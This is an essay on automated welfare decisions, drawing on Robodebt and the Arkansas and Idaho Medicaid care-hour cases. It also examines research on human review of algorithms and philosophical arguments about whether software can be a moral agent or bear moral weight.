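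The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and a first class action settlement paid people about $112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024 and later agreed to a new one, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at $475 million. Including legal and administrative costs, the total is up to $548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

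### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to assess how much help a disabled person needs to live at home, a question much closer to welfare. Both states pay for this help through Medicaid.

An Arkansas programme paid for help with washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet and similar tasks. For about seventeen years, nurses visited each person and used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of care to authorise. The Supreme Court of Arkansas' decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes how the state switched to a formula in January 2016. Nurses still asked 286 questions, but software used the answers to place each person in one of 23 tiers. The state had assigned a number of hours to each tier, from 6 to 81 a week, and nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

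Seven people sued after their weekly hours of care fell by an average of 43 per cent. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with everything he does, went from 56 hours to 32. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and that she had been left in soiled clothes until her skin became irritated. She couldn't afford more care and had no family or friends nearby.

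A nurse who noticed that Jones had nobody nearby could have added hours under the old system, but under the new one she could only record answers to the questions on the form.

Idaho's software set each person's annual budget for services. An assessor visited the person, spoke to a relative or guardian, and ticked boxes about needs such as feeding, toileting and nursing. The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, known in court as K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then made further adjustments. She had to plan a year of services within the final figure.

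The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state had arrived at these amounts. The state began with records of 3,512 people and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or absurd, including one with a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and these substantially under-represented one region of the state.

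State officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15 per cent of people. They pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget allowed, but the judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Hundreds of people could still have too little to meet their needs. The state had never checked how many did, and it had not recalculated the amounts every year, although it knew it needed to.

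The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The case is still not over, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed it up. The ACLU of Idaho represents the claimants, and its *K.W. v. Armstrong* complains that the state has yet to introduce a fair system.

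### What better software could have prevented

Some of these failures were technical, and engineers could have fixed them without changing the policy. Idaho could have cleaned its records, tested its tool and updated it. Arkansas's software also had coding errors. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that it had mishandled cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly cut their hours.

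Robodebt would have been harder to fix with better software. Someone who earned $26,000 in a year might have earned $1,000 every fortnight, $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or all of it in one month. No algorithm can distinguish these cases using only the annual total. The department needed different information, such as payslips, and collecting it would have reduced the savings that made the scheme attractive to ministers.

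The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had also received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. According to the Royal Commission, the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The scheme continued until after the government's senior lawyer advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

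The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but cleared the other four people it investigated. It referred no one for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. The officials' dishonesty was a human failure that more accurate software would not have corrected.

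The officials' case for the scheme also assumed that old mismatches between tax records and reported income must represent large uncollected debts. The Royal Commission criticised this assumption in passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. A mismatch didn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the overpayments when they reviewed about 20,000 files for each of the earlier years.

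In Arkansas, the courts ruled on how the state had introduced the formula and did not decide whether it measured need well. The official notice of the new rules did not mention the formula, and a letter told recipients that their programme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. State legislators approved an emergency rule that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Under the courts' reasoning, even a poor formula could have survived if the state had given clear notice of it.

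The Arkansas evidence also doesn't show that the formula was worse than the nurses overall. By May 2016 the formula had cut hours for 47 per cent of recipients and raised them for 43 per cent. Some of those who gained may have been getting too little before, and individual nurses may well have treated similar people differently. Even if the formula had sorted people into tiers perfectly, that would not have determined how many hours each tier deserved, because the state chose those numbers.

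The legislature created a different weakness in Idaho's appeals. The programme's stated purposes included independence, individual choice and quality of life. But a manager could raise a budget on appeal only if the person needed more for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the state's regulations defined. The manager considered quality of life only if its decline had led to health or safety problems. A man whose budget no longer covered the help he needed to see his friends might have had no grounds for an increase, even if the software had recorded his disability accurately.

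### Passing difficult cases to a person

One common proposal is to let software decide the straightforward cases and pass the others to a person. Computer scientists call this deferral. If x stands for the recorded facts of a case, the system should defer when

L_S(x) > L_H(x) + c

where L_S is the expected loss if the system decides, L_H is the expected loss if a person decides, and c is the cost of the review.

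Suppose a care agency treats wrongly cutting someone's hours as a loss of $10,000, and a review costs $300 in staff time.

| Case | System's chance of error | System's expected loss | Reviewer's chance of error | Reviewer's expected loss plus cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual combination of illnesses | 12% | $1,200 | 4% | $700 | Reviewer |
| Common condition | 6% | $600 | 4% | $700 | System |
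| Unusual combination, overworked reviewer | 12% | $1,200 | 10% | $1,300 | System |

The rule sensibly accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. But someone still has to choose the $10,000 figure, which means putting a price on going without breakfast or lying in a wet bed.

Now suppose 100 people have identical records, and the system would reduce the hours of care for all of them. Ninety-eight have a relative who can make up the difference, but two have nobody, and the form has no question about this. In each case, the system has a 2 per cent chance of error and an expected loss of $200, while even a reviewer who never made a mistake would cost $300. The system therefore decides all 100 cases, and two people go without the care they need.

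The rule has worked by its own standard, since reviewing everyone would cost $30,000 and the two mistakes together count as $20,000. But if the agency had asked about relatives on the form, it could have reviewed just those two cases for $600. The rule can't distinguish them because their records are identical to the other 98. This is the irreducible error that Lundberg and colleagues found in predictions of children's grades, and here all of it falls on people with nobody to help them.

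The estimate of L_S may also be much too low, because developers have to work it out from past cases, and a wrongful cut may appear in the records only if somebody successfully appeals. If 20 of the 100 people had nobody, but only one in ten of those 20 appealed and won, the records would show an error rate of 2 per cent instead of 20 per cent, and the expected loss would appear to be $200 instead of $2,000. Robodebt's records would have been especially misleading, because the department treated people who couldn't disprove a debt as owing it.

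Deferring to human reviewers can sometimes work even when the system lacks the decisive fact. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models to account for how well a human decision-maker would do, including one who had information the model lacked. If people who live alone are more likely to have no help, and reviewers have judged their cases better than the system has, a model can learn to pass those cases to reviewers. This requires reliable records of how the reviewers' decisions turned out, and a recorded fact, such as living alone, that tends to accompany the missing one.

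Robodebt's designers could have anticipated the problem without any learning, because the annual figure doesn't show when a person earned the money. A cautious rule would have referred nearly everyone who claimed for only part of a year to a staff member.

An agency can also arrange reviews that don't depend on the system's estimate. It can check a random sample of cases, which would reveal that a question was missing from the form even if it didn't find everyone affected. It can also let a nurse flag a case or let the person ask for a review, but some people can't make that request themselves. An Idaho service coordinator testified that almost none of her clients could fill in a request for a hearing, and nearly 39 per cent of people in the programme had no legal guardian or conservator. The judge therefore ordered the state to find each person a competent helper, who had to commit to the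 appeal before the state could confirm a cut.

Individual review can also take longer. Under the new Robodebt settlement, people may choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expect to make between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want someone to assess their case instead will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

### What reviewers need

Of these cases, Idaho's provides the best evidence that human review can restore what a formula leaves out. Before the state abolished its reconsideration process, in which a person reviewed the software's figure, 62 per cent of the budgets reviewed rose. People with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't mean that 62 per cent of all budgets were too low. Some of the increases may also have been wrong. But so high a figure is hard to explain unless the reviewers were finding needs that the formula had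 missed or undervalued.

Those reviewers could change the result, but the Arkansas nurses who met the people whose hours fell could not, partly because of federal policy. In an email filed in court, the federal Medicaid agency told the state that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back to the manager but could not change a budget. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains of a similar limit in Australia's newer automated assessments, where a reviewer can apparently only order another assessment, after which the system decides again.

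Robodebt had even less review. The Royal Commission found that "there was no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during its main automated phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). Some people took their debts to a tribunal and won, and numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

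Reviewers also need access to the information behind the result. In Idaho, part of a person's budget depended on scores from a test booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. Because a publisher owned the copyright, the state let people look at parts of the booklet but not copy them or use them at a hearing. If an assessor had added up the scores wrongly, the person could not have proved it. The judge held that this restriction also violated due process.

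Even reviewers with the right information and enough authority may defer too readily to the software. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the older evidence, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

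The average conceals a difference between tasks. Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better to begin with, and to do harm when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The systems in these experiments are old now, and as AI improves, there will be fewer tasks that people do better. But judging a person's care needs may remain one of them if the reviewer can visit the person and the software has only a form.

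More recent work suggests that training people to use AI doesn't stop them from relying on it too much. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and the errors were much more frequent than normal, though that ought to have made the doctors more suspicious.

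Information about a case can help more than an AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. This was because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not allow for the overlap with what they had already seen in the image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to have them work together.

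The child-protection teams in Larimer County seem to have used their score well, and they knew the allegation, which the score left out. They also discussed each report before checking the score, which may have made them less likely to defer to it, though the trial didn't test this. A reviewer in Arkansas who received only the 286 answers and the resulting tier would have been in a much weaker position. She might have caught an arithmetic mistake, but she would have had to ask Louella Jones to find out that Jones had nobody nearby.

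## Does judging welfare require moral agency?

A nurse who visited Louella Jones would know from her own life what it is like to be hungry or ashamed. As far as anyone can tell, a computer program has never felt either. Some philosophers think this prevents software from making moral decisions. In their view, such decisions require a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does.

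A decision can be wrong, lack moral worth, or have nobody to answer for it, and software that isn't a moral agent might fail in only one of these ways. Suppose a care manager restores the 40 hours of care a week that Jones needs, but only because her cousin is his friend. His decision is right, but it has no moral worth, meaning that he deserves no moral credit for it, because he wouldn't have done the same for a stranger. He is still answerable, because an auditor can ask him to explain himself. Jones has more to lose from a wrong decision than from either of the other failures.

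### Moor's grades of ethical agent

Moor (2006) distinguished four grades of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*. Most of the examples below come from Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*.

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has ethical consequences | A kettle that can burn someone |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers have built in safe or honest behaviour | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
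| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide | The Andersons' medicine-reminder program |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | An adult human being |

The Arkansas formula belongs in the first row because, although it had serious consequences, nothing in it represented hunger as bad for anyone. Formosa and Ryan say a neural network trained on ethical data could be an explicit agent if it can adjust to new situations. They think simple versions, each limited to one kind of problem, are already possible. They suggest that a version able to handle almost any moral situation would be the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent, even if it felt nothing.

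Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that explicit and full ethical agents are the same, because nothing could identify moral problems and respond adequately to them without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

### Feeling and valuing

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, who give to charity and protect vulnerable people without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms already resemble them in some of the work they do. Her argument runs as follows:

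1. To act for a moral reason, one has to value something, such as another person's comfort.
2. Only a being that can feel is able to value anything.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons, and they aren't moral agents.

She gives the example of a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says the struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea how sore arms feel. Its so-called values could only be "items on a list", perhaps with a weight for each.

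Véliz sees too little evidence that algorithms or rocks feel anything, though she accepts that she can't prove either feels nothing. Some of her other evidence is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it, but language models now often revise their advice when a user points out something they missed. She could reply that this is just a more complicated reaction to an input, but she would then have to explain how responding to a reason differs from reacting to an input, without assuming that responding to a reason requires feeling.

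Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that valuing does not require feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything, and can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. On a popular theory, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. If that is right, a robot with no consciousness could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason.

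These examples show that particular beliefs and desires can lack any feeling, but not that a being with no feelings at all could want something. The woman wants the marker because she wants to share her knowledge, and she may want to share it because she enjoys teaching. If she had never enjoyed or minded anything, it is less clear that she would want the marker, even if her hand still reached for it. Semler replies that an abstract goal need not feel like anything either. The disagreement is about whether a desire is defined only by what it does or partly by how things feel to whoever has it, and neither side has a decisive argument.

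*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) offers a different reason for doubting that moral agency requires consciousness. People seem able to judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. Gudmunsen limits this argument to non-humans, since one could reply that we do know other people are conscious. This restriction weakens the argument, because nearly all our practice in recognising moral agents has been with humans. People can also be good at recognising something without knowing what it requires, as merchants recognised gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

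Even if Véliz is right that valuing requires feeling, her argument shows only that the robot deserves no credit for carrying the shopping and no blame for dropping it. The robot might still deliver the shopping correctly. She also doubts that software would reach the right verdicts. A programmer might tell a system not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. But that mistake comes from the proxy, and a father who can't bear to see his daughter cry might make it too. To show that a lack of feeling leads to wrong verdicts, Véliz needs her further claim that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it.

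### Whether recognising harm takes experience

Véliz doesn't require a judge to have felt the same pain as the person concerned. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because other pains have given him some idea of what she is going through. Véliz says that when we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and may even flinch.

Semler answers that there is also a concept of pain that doesn't depend on having felt it. A being with only this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. The philosopher Rodogno would disagree. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She could work out a lot about colours, but he thinks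 she couldn't grasp why some are calming. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

How well software can judge welfare depends a lot on how much detail the decision needs. People have often described how painful and humiliating it is to lie in soiled clothes, and software can learn from those descriptions that it is bad. Judging how bad one thing is compared with another is much harder. The judge in the James case had to weigh the ordeal of CPR against the chance of more family visits. His own experience of pain and family life presumably gave him a rough sense of how much each mattered. A system without feelings would have to get that sense entirely from what other people have said and done.

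But experience can also mislead. A healthy doctor who imagines months on a ventilator may be imagining how he would feel, not how the patient feels. Dr Danbury made a similar mistake about what David James needed for a worthwhile life. Software without experiences can't project its own feelings onto a patient, though it may project other people's. Researchers could find out whether it would make more mistakes than the doctor.

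Véliz cites research in which the psychopaths who were more tolerant of pain also tended to be more callous, and suggests that not feeling much pain may make people indifferent to the pain of others. But people can be indifferent to pain they recognise. For example, a torturer may know exactly what will hurt. Semler reports the philosopher Aaltola's view that psychopaths are good at representing what someone else feels but bad at sharing the feeling. This suggests that one can recognise suffering without sharing it. It doesn't show that a being that had never suffered could recognise it, because psychopaths have felt pain and disappointment of their own.

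Better evidence could come from people born unable to feel physical pain. If they rated the severity of injuries much as people who had suffered those injuries did, that would show that people can learn a good deal about pain from others. But they have been frightened and embarrassed, so they would have some experience of suffering to draw on.

Researchers could test software more directly by giving a system and several nurses the same information about patients awaiting a treatment, asking both to predict how distressing it will be, and comparing the predictions with what the patients later report. If experience matters, the system should do worst where people have written little about what something is like. Infants and people with advanced dementia can't describe being cold or thirsty, but a nurse can draw on her own memories of both. These patients also can't tell researchers whose prediction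 was right, so the test would have to rely on signs such as crying, poor sleep or pulling away when touched. If the system did as well as the nurses, that would be evidence that recognising harm doesn't require understanding suffering as they do, though it wouldn't show that the system had that understanding.

### Right decisions without right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a different argument, which doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they thought that the usual objections to autonomous weapons were too contingent, because they relied on shortcomings that better technology might remove. Their own argument can be put like this:

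1. Whoever makes decisions about life and death should act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs a suitable mental state, such as a belief and a desire, or an attitude of taking something to count in favour of an act.
3. Machines have no such mental states.
4. So even a machine that made no mistakes could not act for the right reasons.
5. There is therefore a pro tanto reason not to let machines make these decisions.

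They compare such a machine with a sociopathic soldier who kills only people he may lawfully kill, but is unmoved by any moral consideration. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending him to war even if he never breaks a rule. They accept that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but distinguish this from a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight, which they think widespread use of autonomous weapons would resemble. They also discuss a racist soldier, whose motives seem to matter even when his conduct is correct.

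Many people would also be uneasy about a sociopathic care manager in Arkansas who noticed everything, always awarded the right number of hours, and didn't care whether Louella Jones ate. Part of the unease is surely a fear of what he would do when nobody was checking. The example rules out mistakes, but that is hard to keep in mind because indifferent people do neglect others in real life. If he had decided thousands of cases correctly, much of the fear would go. The remaining concerns would be that he deserved no credit, and perhaps that Jones would dislike having her meals depend on someone who didn't care about her.

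So this argument, if sound, shows that a machine's decisions lack moral worth, but it can't show that they would be wrong, because it assumes that they might all be right. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people. In decisions about care hours, even a small difference in how many people go hungry ought to matter more than whether the decision-maker has good motives.

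*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) raises another objection. Soldiers usually act for the right reasons but sometimes act for the wrong ones, which a machine can't do, so the paper argues that the machine is preferable unless the soldiers it would replace are ideal. Similarly, in care, a real manager may cut someone's hours because he dislikes her or has a budget to meet. But although software has no motives of its own, it can still serve those of the people who introduce it. The promised savings were among the motives for introducing the Robodebt software.

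Semler's account of belief and desire, if correct, would also mean that a machine could in principle have the necessary mental states. It wouldn't show that any existing system has them, and Semler doesn't claim that one does.

### The son and the app

The machine in that argument makes the decision itself, but *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) begins with one that only gives advice. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them to stop, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing for whatever is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do.

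A friend tells Adam about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. It can reproduce very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam consults it, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly. He contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to mend his car. Neither of them has done anything shallow. Anyone with the right skills can solve Brian's problem for him, but Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, thinks that nobody can do the same for Adam. He concludes that machines can't make moral decisions:

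1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it, and he can't escape responsibility by passing it to someone else.
2. A decision can belong to someone in this way only if it makes sense to suppose that he might feel remorse about it.
3. It makes no sense to suppose this of a machine, which has no life for guilt to blight and no face or body that could express remorse convincingly.
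4. So a machine can't make a moral decision of its own.

Adam would have been just as foolish if he had called a panel of human ethicists and obeyed them without thinking. Sparrow can accept this, since the decision would still have been Adam's. But then the example shows that Adam has a duty to think, not that the app's advice was bad.

Adam also faces two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what he should do, which may depend on his promises, the three people who need organs, and what he could live with afterwards. The other is what would be good for Zack. Ten more years would be just as good or bad for Zack if he had a different son, or if a doctor who had never met him were deciding. The three patients affect what is good for Zack only so far as he would want to help them. A best-interests judgement tries to answer the question about Zack, but Sparrow's argument is mainly about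 what Adam should do.

Sparrow himself says moral questions have right answers, and that Adam can't make an answer right just by approving of it. He also thinks Adam can properly ask the doctors about Zack's likely quality of life. Whether such a life would be worth living isn't a medical fact, as Sparrow might add, but the answer still doesn't depend on whether the person or machine giving it could feel remorse.

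Sparrow also argues that someone who has faced a decision like Adam's can help him see what is at stake, and that her experience gives weight to words that would otherwise be banal. In his view, a machine has no such experience, so it can only advise as a book does. Sparrow adds that nobody can calculate a moral adviser's reliability the way they can calculate a mechanic's.

This is too strong for advice about welfare. If a carer keeps predicting that residents will be happier in quieter rooms, and the residents keep asking to move back, their families have a good reason to trust her less. Software's predictions can be checked in the same way, but only when people can show or say how things turned out.

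### Who answers for the decision

Sparrow's argument is more successful as an account of responsibility. Adam remains responsible whatever the app recommends, just as the designers or users of a care system are responsible for what it does. If they can't anticipate the moral questions that will arise when the system is used, Sparrow thinks this may be a strong reason not to use it when the stakes are high.

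Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that software could be a moral agent without having a mind. According to Formosa and Ryan, Floridi and Sanders require an artificial agent to interact with its surroundings, operate autonomously and adapt. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of some moral good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right mental states. On this view, a learning system that cut Louella Jones's hours could be accountable without being responsible. The formula that actually cut them would hardly qualify as an agent, because it did not adapt.

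Floridi and Sanders's approach lets engineers identify a harmful system and repair it or switch it off without settling whether it has a mind. Véliz objects that tornadoes can also act without human help. This is a fair objection to treating autonomy as a sign of moral agency, but a tornado doesn't adapt as a learning system can. She also denies that anyone can identify a moral agent without judging it responsible. The disagreement is partly about words, since all three agree that a system with no mind isn't morally responsible.

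But she is right to worry about how officials would use the word "accountable". If a state said that its software was accountable for cutting Jones's hours, the people who designed, bought and supervised it might avoid explaining themselves. Punishing the software wouldn't help either. As Véliz points out, locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because freedom means nothing to it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to interpret and respond to human blame, because they will inevitably make mistakes. A care system with that ability might learn from complaints, but Jones would still need someone to restore her hours and explain why she had lost them.

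Some philosophers fear that when a system makes its own decisions, neither its developers nor its owners will be fully responsible for them. Formosa and Ryan compare this with owning a dog. An owner can be answerable for what the dog does even though he doesn't fully control it, and the law could likewise require the manufacturers or owners of automated systems to take full legal responsibility. An injured person would then have someone to claim against, though not necessarily someone who had behaved badly. Legislators and agencies can therefore make someone answerable for a system's decisions even though software isn't a moral agent.

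### Practical wisdom

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, expect software to make wrong decisions, however clear it is who answers for them. They start from Aristotle's distinction between good habits and practical wisdom, the ability to tell what a particular situation calls for. Someone with only good habits is like a nice teenager, who means well and usually behaves well, but doesn't know when to make an exception. Groff and Symons accept for the sake of argument that AI could get this far. They don't think it could get any further:

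1. Acting well in every situation takes practical wisdom, including the ability to tell when to break a rule and which of two values matters more.
2. Practical wisdom doesn't consist in following rules or in generalising from earlier cases.
3. Software can only follow rules or generalise from examples.
4. So software can't have practical wisdom, and it can't be relied on where good habits aren't enough.

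In one of Groff and Symons's examples, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away. You then get a chance to hear Primus, a rock band you have wanted to see all your life, but you would have to stay overnight. Some people would forgive you for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a machine to be just as unable to weigh the promise against the concert.

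Groff and Symons raise a harder problem about medicine, where respect for a patient sometimes conflicts with fairness to others. Developers might train a system on examples of each, but the system would also need a way to choose which to apply. Developers could add a third set of examples for that, but Groff and Symons suggest that something might then have to rank those as well.

A trained model can avoid this regress. Its developers can train it on whole cases in which both values are at stake, adjusting all its numbers together, so they don't need a separate set of examples for each value. The formula for the photograph of a violent husband worked in a similar way, since the weight of one fact depended on another. People also have to decide which value should come first, and Groff and Symons explain this by saying that a wise person has a power to do it. That names the ability without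 explaining how it works, so it gives no reason to think that only such a power could produce the same verdicts.

Groff and Symons also say that practical wisdom can't be turned into a program "by definition". If so, nothing software does will count as practical wisdom, even if it always gives the same answers as a wise person. But a definition can't show that its answers will be different. Their main chatbot example, a DeepMind system from 2022, is also old. It followed 19 rules and couldn't settle conflicts between them. Current language models can, although tests of how well they weigh considerations have given mixed results.

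Their best point, about conformity, is that machine learning systems are built to produce outputs that are normal or probable given their training data. Suppose most residents of a care home enjoy eating together, but one man has eaten alone for forty years and dreads the dining room. A system that had learned from the others might seat him with them, and might give too little weight to his habits even if someone had recorded them. That would be the wrong decision, and people whose interests differ most from everyone else's would be most at risk of such errors.

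If Groff and Symons are right, software should become less accurate as a person's values get more unusual, and its accuracy should fall faster than that of people who know the person. Existing tests of preference predictors can't settle this. The synthetic patients in Cheng and colleagues' study, for instance, had very similar preferences.

An agency also has to compare software with the staff it actually has. According to Groff and Symons, Aristotle thought that practical wisdom was beyond the young and even beyond busy or distracted adults, and many care managers are busy or distracted. Groff and Symons say they would hesitate to let someone with a nice teenager's judgement make complex, high-risk medical decisions, and that seems right for a case like David James's. But many mistakes in welfare decisions are much simpler, such as missing that Louella Jones had nobody to make her dinner,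 which a nice teenager would have noticed on a visit.

### Competence without agency

Moral competence is the ability to reach morally right verdicts reliably across varied cases. None of these arguments shows that software must be a moral agent to have it. Formosa and Ryan suggest that software might acquire it much as programs became expert at the board game Go, without anyone writing down rules for expert play. The comparison is only partly helpful. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because every game has a winner, but no comparable result shows whether it was good for a man to spend the last year of his life on a ventilator.

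Gudmunsen thinks that software could in principle become a moral agent, even without consciousness, but that no existing system is one. A system might respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible for its verdicts, because it relies on moral deference, taking moral conclusions from others on trust. Designed systems also generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen considers artificial evolution the most promising way to avoid both problems.

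Deference is less of a problem for someone who only wants good decisions. A new nurse who turns her patients every two hours because the ward sister told her to can prevent bedsores as well as a nurse who has thought about why it matters. Her deference causes trouble if the instruction is bad, or if moving a dying patient causes him agony. The nurse might see the pain on his face and stop, without needing a theory of moral agency. Software would have to detect his distress and give it enough weight to override the schedule. Researchers could test whether it does so without first deciding whether it is a moral agent.

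## If the algorithm's decision were right, could it still be wrong to let it decide?

Suppose software passed every test and set care hours as well as the best nurses in Arkansas. Louella Jones would get the 40 hours a week she needs, but some philosophers think the state would still wrong her by letting the software decide.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues this about grave decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a doctor has to her patient or a judge to a defendant. She relies on the idea of recognition respect, which she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. To show someone recognition respect is to give proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that he is a person. Nobody has to earn it. Her argument runs as follows:

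1. Someone facing a life-changing decision is entitled to recognition respect from those who have duties to him.
2. A correct result isn't enough for this. Someone must also bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person, knowing what it will do to his life, and taking responsibility for it even if it is right.
3. Software can't bear this weight, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
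4. If a doctor or judge merely reports what the software concluded, nobody bears the weight.
5. So the doctor or judge denies the person recognition respect, even if every expert agrees with the result.

The third step depends on the disputed arguments about moral agency. But Susienka adds that even a machine that could bear moral responsibility would lack the relationship that gives a doctor her duties.

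In the James case, Peter Jackson heard from the family and the doctors over two days and then issued a decision in his own name. If Susienka is right, this gave David James something that the same answer from a program would not have, although he may never have known about the hearing. Surgeons who mock a patient under anaesthetic seem to wrong him even if he never finds out, which suggests that the hearing could matter to James even if he didn't know about it, though some people will doubt this.

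Susienka also thinks that delegation degrades the person who delegates. She follows John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy breaks down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to send a particular man to prison may start to wonder whether the law is too harsh, but she has less occasion to if software passes the sentence. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) adds the practical worry that people who stop making legal decisions may lose the skill they need to check the software. An agency could guard against that by having its staff decide some of the cases themselves, as pilots practise landing by hand.

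Susienka's supporting claim that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case" is wrong. If a treatment works for only 2 in 100 patients like Mr James, that is a good reason to doubt that it will work for him, and his doctors would have been negligent to ignore it. She is right that he deserved attention to whatever made him unlike the other 99, but paying that attention is also a way of getting the decision right.

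### Wronged without being harmed

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, discuss Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge consulted a commercial risk score called COMPAS, although its maker warned against using it for sentencing, and sentenced Loomis in the maximum range. Loomis might well have received the same sentence without the score. Racial bias doesn't explain what was wrong either, because he is white and the software appeared to disadvantage Black defendants. Rubel and colleagues think the court still wronged him, because he couldn't find out how the software had assessed him and use that to argue his case.

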